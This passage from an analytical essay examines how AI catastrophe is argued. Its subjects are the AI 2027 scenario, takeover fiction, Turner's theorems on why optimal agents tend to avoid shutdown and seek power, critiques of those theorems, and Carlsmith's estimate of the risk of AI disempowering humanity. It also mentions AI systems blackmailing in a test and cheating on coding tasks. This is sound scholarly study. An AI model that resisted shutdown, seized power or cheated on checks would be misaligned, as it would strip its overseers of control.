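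Kokotajlo admits that the probability of exactly this scenario is "extremely small" and expects the real future to resemble it only broadly. Alexander describes it as an "80th percentile fast" scenario, meaning that about four futures in five would move more slowly. Before publication, Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI research would rapidly accelerate had moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year and, according to Alexander, because changing it would have been annoying.

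A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* thought the scenario's title was a strange choice because, if the forecasters' medians fell in 2028 or later, the warning would look false shortly before people needed it. The reply was that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for each of the scenario's timeline forecasters. Both points can be true, as the bridge example showed, but a title is too short to explain the difference between a mode and a median. When a reader later wrote that the authors had told everyone there was a year left, or maybe two, the AI Futures Project called this uncharitable and pointed to its published probability distributions. Another comment in that exchange said the number had become the project's claim to fame.

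AI 2027's co-authors describe their purposes differently. Kokotajlo says that the team wrote it with no particular lesson in mind. Alexander hoped that it would either make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible" or push doubters to say exactly where they disagreed. Lifland told Frazier that society was paying nowhere near enough attention to the possibility and that a detailed account might change this. These accounts could all be accurate, since a person can sincerely try to predict the future and also choose a persuasive form, though no single author can speak for the whole team's motives.

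Authors may also misremember their reasons. In the interview with Sun, Kokotajlo corrects an earlier answer about where the 2021 post began. He also says at first that AI 2027 took five people more than half a year, and later that it took a full year. These slips are minor, but people generally find it harder to recall a motive than a work schedule.

### Fables, novels and the story of Sable

Some writers want to raise a possibility without asserting it. Bostrom's fable of the sparrows, which opens the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, stops before the owl arrives, and the narrator does not know how it ends. The fable leaves readers to consider whether the sparrows should learn to tame an owl before bringing one home, and gives them no date or probability to dispute. Bostrom may or may not have chosen the form for this reason.

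Other authors write stories to answer people who ask how a catastrophe would happen. The pseudonymous writer Gwern's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* (2022) follows a machine-learning experiment that becomes a global takeover. Gwern offers it to help readers who cannot imagine a sudden takeover using only known techniques, and links many of its steps to published research. The links can show that each ingredient exists, but not that the ingredients would combine as they do in the plot.

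Max Harms, a MIRI researcher and novelist, writes fiction to reach people whom papers don't reach. Harms's novel *Red Heart* is about China and human-level AI. Harms complains that almost no fiction reflects the AI that now exists, and thinks that stories can give people a feel for technology they have never dealt with. Harms cites readers who say that an earlier novel, *Crystal Society*, alerted them to the risks of AI. These reports come from people who noticed an effect and got in touch, so they can't establish how common it is. Harms also grew up reading *Dune* and later became interested in transforming humanity through technology, but recognizes that the same temperament might explain both the reading and the interest.

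Harms also warns that fiction spreads mistakes as easily as truths. Because of films, many people think that a silencer makes a gun quiet or that a bullet knocks its victim backwards. Such errors spread best where the audience has no experience to check them against, as with superintelligence. Harms concludes that authors should make clear which parts they have invented.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, mixes fiction with argument throughout. According to Barnett and colleagues, nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is a story, and one of the book's three parts is a story about an AI named Sable. The chapter on why AI would acquire the wrong goals includes a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens watching Earth, and more than 1,400 words about a company, Galvanic, that trains an AI named Mink. Sable's story can show one way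 a catastrophe might unfold once an AI has goals that conflict with ours, but not that AI would have such goals, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose Sable's.

### The argument against fictional evidence

Yudkowsky warned against a closely related use of stories in 2007. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* begins by noting that authors select events for their appeal. It quotes Bostrom's remark that films never show humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning. Such an extinction may be far more probable than heroes fighting off a robot invasion, but it would be dull to watch.

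Yudkowsky argues that correcting for such biases would not be enough, because most of the work of reasoning is finding a hypothesis worth considering. Suppose a very specific claim has 100 bits of improbability, so its odds are about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds. After 98 bits the odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and five more bits bring them to 8 to 1, or 89%. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the claim a serious candidate. Someone who starts a discussion by asking whether machines will keep us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped gathering that evidence and taken the hypothesis from a screenwriter.

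A story borrowed from fiction shapes the discussion even if nobody believes it. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like the film *2001* or the film *A.I.*, which left out every other possibility. People who have seen the Borg, the cold half-machine villains of *Star Trek*, expect brain implants to make people cold. Yudkowsky thinks the worst effect is that other people's inventions stop us from using our own imagination.

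The essay leaves open the possibility that a novelist's choice reflects a real forecast, in which case it deserves as much weight as the novelist's judgement. A scenario forecast is openly presented as its authors' real forecast, so its value as evidence depends on how well they forecast. Alexander's rewriting should add nothing to that value.

Yudkowsky has continued to write fiction about AI, and readers have argued over whether it commits the fault that the essay describes. In one long dialogue, two mechanical beings, Klurl and Trapaucius, discuss some distant "fleshlings". Trapaucius is sure the fleshlings will think in a way that machines find normal and obedient. Klurl replies that this prediction is far too narrow and lists many ways they might differ. When they arrive, the planet turns out to be present-day Earth, where Klurl's examples are true. In the preface, Yudkowsky describes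 the piece as best considered nonfiction framed as a fictional dialogue.

One reader objected that Klurl is right by coincidence, and wrote a parody to show it. In the parody, Twoicus fears that a random device will next display 8,888,888,888. Oneicus offers sillier and sillier reasons why it won't, and then the number comes up. Although Oneicus's reasons were bad, Twoicus never had a good reason to expect that number. The reader thought the arrival on Earth makes Klurl's arguments seem right in the same undeserved way.

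Another reader defended the dialogue on the grounds that Klurl never predicts the examples will come true and objects only to Trapaucius ruling them out. The examples are true of Earth, so nobody has to wonder whether they are possible. The defender said that a story about someone who prays and then wins the lottery is misleading, since most people who pray for a win lose. A story about someone who takes a woodworking class and then builds a table is fair, since that often happens. Judging whether a story is fair therefore requires a view of how often such things happen. The two sides of the AI debate disagree about exactly this, so a story cannot settle it.

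Without the arrival on Earth, the story still contains an argument against overconfidence, supported by real examples from human evolution, and to that extent the charge against Yudkowsky fails. The ending adds no evidence, because Yudkowsky chose the planet. Klurl's victory also doesn't count against every kind of optimism about AI. As a third reader pointed out, people who trust today's systems argue that a particular training method has taught a particular system to follow instructions well enough, not that obedience is the natural way for any mind to think. Trapaucius never makes the argument about training.

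### Inevitability, advocacy and parables

Huang complains that AI 2027 makes the future feel like something that happens to people. AI 2027 advertises its authors' forecasting credentials and then tells one smooth story, which leaves newcomers thinking that the outcome is more or less fixed. Someone who wants to prevent that outcome learns little about where to intervene. Huang mentions a friend working in AI safety who came away discouraged. Dai compares AI 2027 to a climate scientist writing a novel about global warming without saying what anyone should do.

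They also found the story hard to evaluate. The research is in separate supplements, and Huang struggled to match particular claims to particular evidence. Both were bothered that the authors describe a single future and then say that the uncertainty around it is enormous. By then, Huang says, readers have fixed on that future. The endings depend on whether a committee votes 6–4 or 4–6, which Huang thought was an oddly neat picture of power.

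Kokotajlo told Huang that the team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. He said policy recommendations would follow, and would make more sense to people who first understood where things were heading. Huang thinks Kokotajlo underrates the effect of a prominent forecast and would have preferred the recommendations to be published with it. Kokotajlo admitted to Sun that he had lost some sleep over the chance that AI companies would use the scenario to raise money or to justify cutting corners on safety. But he argued that companies would otherwise find another excuse, and that people in a car heading for a cliff need to talk about it even if the driver might speed up.

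According to Sun, the computer scientist Ben Recht argues more broadly that forecasts and expert surveys mix observation with advocacy, because their makers always frame them to advance their own goals. Alexander's wish to make short timelines feel plausible fits this description. But if the criticism covers surveys as well as scenarios, it is no reason to prefer a plain report to a story, and a forecaster with an agenda may still be right. It is a reason for readers to check the choices a forecaster could most easily slant, such as where the story starts and which surprises it leaves out.

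Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, calls AI 2027 masterful at making things vivid but "dead on arrival" as science, because it has no serious analysis of alternatives. AI 2027's authors answer that they think of the future as a tree, and drew only two branches because their resources were limited. The two endings make the story less fatalistic, but they split late, and superhuman AI arrives on the same schedule in both, so a reader who doubts that schedule gets no alternative. Dai and Huang wanted something closer to a book in which readers choose what happens, with turning points marked throughout. They granted that even one long story describes a path, which a percentage from a prediction market does not.

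A branch can also blur the line between forecast and illustration. The authors present "Slowdown" as their best guess at how humanity might muddle through. A commentary published by MIRI criticizes its "wildly optimistic miracles" and calls for it to be labelled as an exercise in hope. Kokotajlo thinks it is, ironically, the most detailed positive vision of AI in existence, and has asked optimists to write better ones.

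So far the invitation has had mixed results. A contest for rival scenarios drew about 15 entries, most of which were poor by Kokotajlo's account. In one entry, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves peacefully to global government. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt responded as Alexander had hoped, calling the predictions "way off" and publishing a different set. The project has continued, and AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) mentions a newer work called AI 2040.

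Barnett and colleagues criticize the parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say an extended metaphor is hard to answer because its premises are unclear, and they find effectively no empirical research in the chapter on the goals of AI. In one of the book's analogies, people try to enslave young dragons, which will roast their masters once grown, whether they grew up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would have given their keepers time to make them safe. Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, made the same argument in 2007.

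The charge that the book substitutes parables for evidence needs qualifying, since Barnett and colleagues themselves report that an online appendix lists six kinds of real misbehaviour by AI systems, including blackmail in a test and cheating on coding tasks. They dispute what this evidence means, arguing that blackmail and cheating are human vices and so poor evidence of alien drives. They use invented cases too. To argue that good behaviour normally counts as evidence of good motives, they describe a coworker whose home-made cookies could in theory be part of a plot to poison the office. The example works because readers know a lot about coworkers and cookies. Nobody knows as much about dragons or superintelligent machines, so parables about them can explain a claim but do little to support it.

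### Using scenarios to test policies

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives a reason for writing scenarios that applies even if nobody believes them. An advocate of a policy tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. If the story keeps becoming implausible, the policy probably has a fault that was hard to see in its abstract description. This method follows one proposal step by step, whereas scenario planning, as *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* explains, compares strategies across several plausible futures.

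The authors found a fault in their own plan by writing it out as a story. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They realised that neither country could check that the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop it, and changed their current policy priorities to match.

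The authors also test other people's proposals by putting them into a story. Retraining displaced workers has helped in earlier periods of automation, but anyone writing a story in which AI can do all office work has to specify which jobs the workers retrain for, and how long before AI can do those too. "Beat China to human-level AI" raises Gwern's question, "Then what?", since a country with a one-year lead still has to decide what to do with the year. Making AI companies pay for the harm they cause may prevent some reckless products. In the scenario's 2027, though, OpenBrain has a rival two months behind it and an AI it may not be able to control, and the authors can't see how the threat of damages would change what happens next. They accept that liability could still matter if the main danger is criminals misusing AI, or as one modest part of a larger package.

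To catch wishful thinking, the authors ask at each point whether every government and company has already done what best serves its interests. A treaty that works only because nobody thinks of cheating fails this test. One reader objected that leaders such as President Trump act on ego or whim, so a story in which everyone follows incentives could itself be unrealistic. The AI Futures Project answered that a plan may rely on irrational behaviour if its author argues for it openly. Another reader pointed out that every scenario makes unstated assumptions about who has the authority to pause development or enforce a rule. These are easy to miss in a story, where a character can give an order and everyone obeys in the next paragraph.

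The essay acknowledges that a scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles and hides how sure its authors are of each part. Yudkowsky mocked this second problem with the titanium sword. The essay also warns that authors may grow too confident in a future because they have spent so long picturing it, and then design policies that work only in that future. It recommends outside reviewers and policies that would hold up in many different futures.

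The authors themselves say that passing the test proves little. They compare a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. The client should demand one, but it isn't enough to win the contract. Failing the test is more informative, provided that several capable people have tried to write the story, since a single author may have lacked the imagination to make a good policy work.

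## Why authors use theorems, and what one set of theorems shows

Some writers on catastrophe turn to mathematics because they have to list every condition a theorem's conclusion depends on, and a reader who follows the proof can check whether any is missing. In a story, a character can act on an assumption that the writer never states. Other writers want to settle an argument that has become vague, or to reach technical readers who ignore essays.

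All of these motives played a part in the history of one claim about AI. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued informally that machines with very different goals would share some aims. A machine for making paperclips and one for curing diseases would both resist shutdown and gather resources, since neither could do its job if it were switched off or had nothing to work with. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, and many warnings that AI could take power from humanity depend on it.

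### Reasons for formalising

Several prominent AI researchers argued publicly about instrumental convergence in 2019. Sceptics thought the idea attributed human instincts to software. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, thought both sides had failed to notice which question they disagreed about. They could have agreed on a description of the world and a range of goals that a machine might have, then asked how often seeking power would be the best way to achieve such a goal. In that form, the question can be answered by calculation. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) answers it for a simplified kind of world.

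Stating an assumption openly also makes it easier to remove. Turner's early proofs assumed that the reward in each situation was drawn independently from the same distribution. A critic could easily have objected that real designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and his colleagues saw this problem too, and found a proof that doesn't need the assumption.

Precise wording also makes mistakes easier to find. When a reader found a counterexample to the claim that power is "always robustly instrumental", Turner agreed that the wording was poor and revised it. Omohundro's looser claim about what machines would tend to do is harder to correct, because a single exception doesn't contradict it.

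The evidence that formal work reaches technical readers is mostly testimony. After finishing his doctorate, Turner wrote that he should have stopped working on power-seeking much earlier, and doubted that anyone would ever look back on it as the key to making AI safe. Among those who disagreed was Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at the AI company DeepMind and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. She often referred DeepMind colleagues to the paper when trying to explain instrumental convergence. She thought a formal paper from NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, was "a much better reference for that audience" than *The Basic AI Drives*.

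Krakovna also told Turner that she had not understood the theory herself until there was a paper about it, so the benefit wasn't only prestige. But she already worked on AI safety, and she doesn't report how many of her colleagues changed their minds.

A formal paper can also lead people to claim too much. Turner objected to how Krakovna had summarised the work in a talk, and she apologised and asked for a better sentence of similar length. Another forum commenter advised against citing the paper as a formal proof of a core argument about AI risk, and pointed out that its title could give that impression. Turner agreed with the advice but thought the paper already contained enough warnings. Those warnings don't help people who know only the title or a one-line summary.

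### The candy example

In reinforcement learning, software called an agent learns from numerical rewards. Turner and colleagues represent the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which resembles a one-player board game. Each possible position is a state. At each step the agent takes an action that moves it to another state, sometimes with an element of chance. Where it goes next depends only on its present state and its action.

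A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. The discount rate, written γ, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.5, a reward one step later counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps later counts a quarter as much. An optimal policy earns the largest possible total discounted reward.

Turner explains the theory with a game about sweets. From the starting state, the agent can go to "candy" or "wait". From "wait", it can go to "chocolate" or "hug". Candy, chocolate and hug are end states, so an agent that reaches one stays there and collects that state's reward at every step.

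Suppose that candy is worth 0.8, waiting 0.3, chocolate 0.9 and a hug 0.2. An agent that chooses candy gets 0.8 at every step. An agent that waits gets 0.3 once and then 0.9 for ever, which, averaged over time with the discount, comes to

(1 − γ) × 0.3 + γ × 0.9

At γ = 0.1 this is 0.36, so the optimal policy takes the candy. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.84, so the optimal policy waits for the chocolate.

Suppose the rewards are unknown, and each is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If γ is close to 0, only the next state's reward matters. Candy and waiting are equally likely to be worth more, so each is the better choice under half of all reward functions. If γ is close to 1, almost all that matters is where the agent ends up. Each of the three end states is equally likely to be the best, and the agent has to wait to reach two of them. Waiting is therefore the better choice under two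 thirds of reward functions, although waiting itself need not earn any reward.

The same reasoning works for larger games. Turner describes a position in noughts and crosses where five moves end the game at once, while a sixth continues it and leads to five other possible final boards. If each final board is equally likely to be the best, the move that continues the game is right for 50% of reward functions, and each move that ends it is right for 10%.

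### Power as average achievable value

People say that money is power because it helps with so many different goals. Turner and colleagues define power in much the same way, as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from a given state:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step.

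In the candy game, an agent at "candy" has no choices left. Its reward is a single random number between 0 and 1, which averages 1/2. An agent at "wait" can take the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. If γ is close to 1, an agent at the start can take the best of three, which averages 3/4. Waiting leads to a state with more power than taking the candy does, so by this definition an agent that waits is seeking power, whether or not it wants power or knows that it has any.

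These averages depend on which reward functions someone considers likely. If only candy ever gave any reward, hardly any reward function would favour waiting. To avoid this problem, Turner and colleagues compare a reward function with every version that shuffles its numbers among the states. Suppose the numbers for the three end states are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them. Two put the 10 on candy, and four put it on chocolate or the hug. Any three different numbers would give the same split.

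The general theorem concerns an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, and compares two sets of outcomes that the agent could settle into. Suppose that relabelling the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and that the sets meet certain conditions about overlap. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

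In this framework, shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into the ghost on the left gets a single "game over" screen, while a player who goes right can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring system.

The conditions about overlap are easy to overlook, but a critic of the paper used an example to show why they matter. Suppose a car on a one-way street is in the first of five parking bays, and can stay there or drive on, but can't reverse. Staying gives the car more power because it keeps all five bays available. But the first bay is the best one for only one reward function in five. If the reward depends mainly on where the car ends up, the other four favour driving on, even though that gives up power.

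Turner replied that the theorem doesn't cover this choice, because a car that stays can also reach the bays ahead. The theory does imply that most reward functions favour stopping somewhere before the last bay, which stood for shutdown in the critic's example. Both were right about the car. The exchange also shows that "agents tend to seek power" is false in general, even in the simple worlds where the theorem applies.

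### From the theorem to human disempowerment

To use the theorem in a warning about humanity, an author needs several bridging assumptions. The left column below lists the theorem's conditions or results, and the right column lists what the warning needs instead.

| What the theorem covers | What the warning needs |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy | A trained system that makes mistakes but behaves similarly |
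| A finite world in which the agent can see everything relevant | The real world, most of which the system can't see |
| Sets of outcomes that match exactly once relabelled | Real choices that match closely enough for a similar result |
| Most shuffled versions of a reward function | The goal that a developer's training actually produces |
| An agent that keeps its own options open | An agent that takes options away from people |
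| Any difference in power, however small | Enough power to disempower humanity permanently |

Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps. They state that their results cover only optimal policies in finite worlds, that most real tasks involve hidden information, and that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to carry over, but they have not proved this.

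A small change to the game can break the exact match that the theorem requires. The critic who described the one-way street also considered a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost moves at random. The screen shows where the ghost is, so no policy that keeps the player alive could guarantee a particular final screen. The certain result of dying at once would have no exact counterpart among the results of surviving, and the theorem would not apply. Few people would expect a randomly moving ghost to make survival less useful, and the paper calls for further work on outcomes that are "almost similar".

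The least formal step in the argument is from keeping options open to taking them from others. In the candy game, the agent that waits harms nobody. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care a lot about the future would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They also write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others.

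### Thorstad's challenges

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), is the most detailed criticism of this bridge. An earlier version was called *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Thorstad thinks that defenders of instrumental convergence often run together three claims, each much stronger than the last. The first is that power would help agents with many goals. The second is that many agents would in fact pursue it. The third is that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. A well-known argument for AI risk, which Carlsmith set out as a series of premises, depends on the third claim.

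Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no chance of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an AI might have many uses for power and still care too much about the effects on people to take it from them.

Thorstad calls the first challenge to the theorem "premise shifting". People who worry about AI need to show that it would try to disempower humanity, but the theorem is about avoiding shutdown. That matters mainly as an answer to someone who says we could simply switch off an AI that tried, and it doesn't explain why an AI would try.

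A defender could reply that an agent that wants to keep its options open would take resources from people or stop them from interfering. Thorstad, drawing on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, answers that disempowering people might also close options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Even an agent that values its options might not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. Power in the technical sense is also useful to an agent that wants to save the whales or help humanity, so an author who wants to show that an agent would use it against people has to say something about the agent's goals.

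The challenge from "threat durability" is about whether the danger would remain after an easy fix. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other but can never leave. Each state might stand for a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by the theorem's reasoning most reward functions would favour entering.

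This leaves defenders of the theorem with two poor options. They can accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, but then engineers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. Or they can say that an intelligent agent would see that the states in Dreamland are nearly the same and treat them as one. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second reply, but points out that it abandons the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

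Dreamland is far-fetched, but the problem it exposes is common. The number of states in a model depends partly on how finely the modeller divides up the world. Another critic observes that a room with a few extra atoms has vastly more possible states than the same room without them, yet nobody would expect a robot to prefer the first room for that reason.

Thorstad's remaining challenge, "motivational inertness", is that an agent acts on the values it has and isn't motivated by facts about shuffled versions of them. Thorstad gives the example of a person who could help an old lady across the street, which they value at 1, or rob her, which they value at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean the person came close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes creates many more shuffled versions in which the person is a criminal, without making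 the person any more dangerous.

A defender could make the count relevant by saying that training might easily have produced one of the other versions. The theorem can't support this, because it includes no model of training. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent agent would be good enough at moral learning to avoid most of the bad versions. To support a related point, Thorstad describes asking GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that GPT-4o could recognise a monstrous plan when someone described it, but it is weaker evidence about how a more capable system would act over a long task when nobody was asking it about ethics.

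### Replies from later theorems

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes the assumption that the agent is optimal. A decision-making procedure is "retargetable" if changing an input, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Suppose that every input that makes Pac-Man run into the ghost has two shuffled versions that make it survive, and that no two fatal inputs share any of these versions. Then, among the shuffled versions of any input, at least twice as many lead to survival as to death.

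This argument depends only on counting inputs, so it doesn't matter how well the agent plays. It covers an agent that picks a final outcome at random and one that tries a few actions and learns which works best, but not one that runs into the ghost whatever its input is.

Turner and Tadepalli use the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge* to explain why this could matter more as AI improves. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room, so no choice of reward can direct it to anything outside. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, is much better at exploring. If its rewards made it stay in the first room for the key, swapping the rewards for keys and swords could make it leave to find a sword. The authors speculate that algorithms are often more impressive because people can direct them to more kinds of outcome, which would also make the theorem apply to them more strongly.

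This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the theory because real systems are never optimal. It is a weaker answer to Thorstad, because it still counts inputs without showing which ones a developer will choose. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world. The results would not be concerning, for instance, if the AI shared human interests or if its decisions were not retargetable.

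Their *Montezuma's Revenge* example suggests a possible reply to Dreamland that they don't make themselves. In part of the example, rewards depend only on which items the agent is carrying, so two screens that show the same items are worth the same. If Dreamland contained no items, its million states would all have the same value, and adding more would not make it more attractive. The modeller would then have a principled reason to count Dreamland as one outcome. But someone would still have to decide which features of the world an AI's goals depend on, which the theorem doesn't determine.

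A theorem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and János Kramár, 2023) comes closer to answering the charge of motivational inertness. The paper considers only goals that are consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assumes that the agent learns one of these. For example, a robot trained entirely inside one building might then have to choose between an off switch and a door to the street. It has learned how much things in the building are worth, but goals that assign different values to what is on the street fit its training equally well. If shutdown leads to one outcome and the street leads to many, more of these goals favour the door.

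The shuffled versions are now goals that the robot could have learned, unlike the robber's values in Thorstad's example. But the argument still assumes that these goals are about equally likely, and training may favour some of them heavily. For example, a robot that has learned to obey people inside the building might go on obeying them in the street. The argument also assumes that the agent learns a goal from this set, which Krakovna accepts is a strong assumption and possibly a false one. She also says that the result is meant for standard reinforcement learning and not for large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, although some version might hold for language models that have had further training.

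None of these theorems is an answer to the charge of premise shifting. They are about avoiding shutdown or reaching a larger set of outcomes, not about how much an agent would harm people to do so. An agent might well conclude that the surest way to avoid shutdown is to disable anyone who could shut it down. Whether it would reach that conclusion depends on its other values, its other options and how well people had protected themselves, and the theorems don't cover any of these.

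### Turner's reassessment

Turner came to doubt the framework for a different reason, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo had raised in an early forum exchange. Ngo argued that optimal behaviour in anything like the real world would be absurdly complex and would take infinite computing power to find, so studying it reveals little about real systems. Turner compared the theory to the spherical cow in the physicists' joke, a simple model that researchers can make more realistic later. Ngo replied that this model had in effect given the cow infinite weight, so it would tear a hole in space instead of rolling downhill. Turner later added a note saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening had been "a serious error".

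Turner's view changed in stages. In a September interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner said that "objective maximization seems like an unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties we want in advanced AI. Turner based this partly on the theorem itself, reasoning that if maximising almost any objective tends to lead to power-seeking, building a maximiser is a poor way to make AI safe. At that point Turner was questioning a way of designing AI, and could still consistently regard optimal policies as a good guide to how a powerful system would behave.

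By February 2023 Turner was also questioning the study of optimal policies. In a post introducing the paper with Tadepalli, Turner wrote of it, "which I consider to be misleading as an alignment frame", where alignment means making an AI's goals match what people want. Turner also wrote that the 2021 paper strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as the thing a trained system tries to obtain. In Turner's later view, rewards shape a system during training without necessarily becoming its goal. For example, a dog that learns to sit by being given biscuits may go on sitting when told, without ever planning how to get more biscuits.

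If this is right, counting reward functions is different from counting the goals that a trained system might have. The proofs still hold, because they are about policies that are optimal by definition. Turner still found the mathematics beautiful, and thought that the newer theorems might apply to realistic systems. In the note on the exchange with Ngo, Turner suggested that the theorems do have interesting implications for systems that plan using goals of their own. Researchers have to investigate by experiment whether training produces such systems.

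### Mathiness and a test for it

Some critics of formal arguments use the word "mathiness", which the economist Paul Romer introduced in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015). Romer criticized papers that mix words and symbols without connecting them tightly, so that an author can prove something about a symbol and then draw a conclusion about whatever the word normally means. One was a growth model with an input called "location", a label that Romer thought had no clear meaning. Romer also worried that mathiness would hurt honest theorists, because telling it from real theory takes a lot of work, and readers who have wasted that effort too often may stop taking any mathematical paper seriously.

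Lipton and Steinhardt borrowed the word in 2018 for their critique of machine-learning papers, to mean mathematics that obscures or impresses when it should clarify. Besides spurious theorems, they criticised the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. The paper included a proof that Adam works on a simpler class of problem than training neural networks usually involves, and other researchers later found an error in the proof. Even if the proof had been correct, readers would have had to assume that success on the simpler problems carries over to the harder ones.

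Lipton and Steinhardt also object to technical terms whose everyday meanings can influence readers without any argument. "Power" is such a term. Turner and colleagues print it in capitals when they mean the formula, but their paper's title uses the ordinary word. A title without suggestive terms might be "For most ways of shuffling any reward function, perfect players keep more outcomes available", with a note that certain conditions apply. That is closer to what they proved, and few people would mistake it for a prediction about humanity.

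A practical way to check for mathiness is to rewrite the argument in plain words and see whether each step still follows. If every step is as convincing as before, the mathematics was decorative, although it may still have impressed readers, as in the nonsense math effect. If a step no longer follows, the mathematics was supporting it. The test can't show whether the proof is correct, so readers need to check it or rely on someone who has. Some steps will turn out to have had no mathematics behind them, and these need their own evidence, however many theorems surround them.

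The candy game loses almost nothing when explained in plain words. Two of the three endings clearly require waiting, so the equations add little beyond the exact effect of the discount. The general theorem, however, loses essential content when paraphrased. "Having more options is usually better" gives the wrong answer about the car on the one-way street, and it doesn't explain how a claim about "most" reward functions can hold without any assumption about which ones are likely. The mathematics is necessary here because readers need the formal conditions to know when the conclusion follows.

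Turner and colleagues wrote the step from the theorems to human disempowerment as a conjecture, in ordinary prose without notation. The dispute is over how the theorems apply to the real world. Thorstad doesn't claim to have found an error in the proofs, and Turner's own doubts are about whether optimal policies are a useful guide to trained systems.

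## Probability estimates and forecasting models attached to scenarios

The power-seeking theorems don't give the probability of a catastrophe. Writers who want a figure usually have to build it from their own judgements, as Carlsmith did in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith was working at the time at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. The report sets out six premises describing how AI could permanently take power from humanity by 2070, and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true. The premises concern systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as science or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would affect those plans.

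| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
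| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 20% doubt about incentives came mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised programs could do the work instead. On the fourth premise, Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to alert people first, but doubted that every company and country would respond well. Carlsmith gave the fifth only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the end of human control. These reasons are sensible, but they would support a credence of 30% or 50% about as well.

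Small changes to the premises' probabilities can substantially change their product. If a reader agrees with Carlsmith on everything else but puts the third and fifth premises at 50% each, the product rises to 8%. At 30% each, it falls to 2.9%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith's central estimate also varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on Carlsmith's mood.

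In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the total to more than 10%. The note gives no new credences for the six premises, so readers can't tell which ones changed.

### Too many stages

Yudkowsky thinks that estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages tend to be too low, and calls the mistake the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six hurdles and gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. Once Trump had cleared four, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

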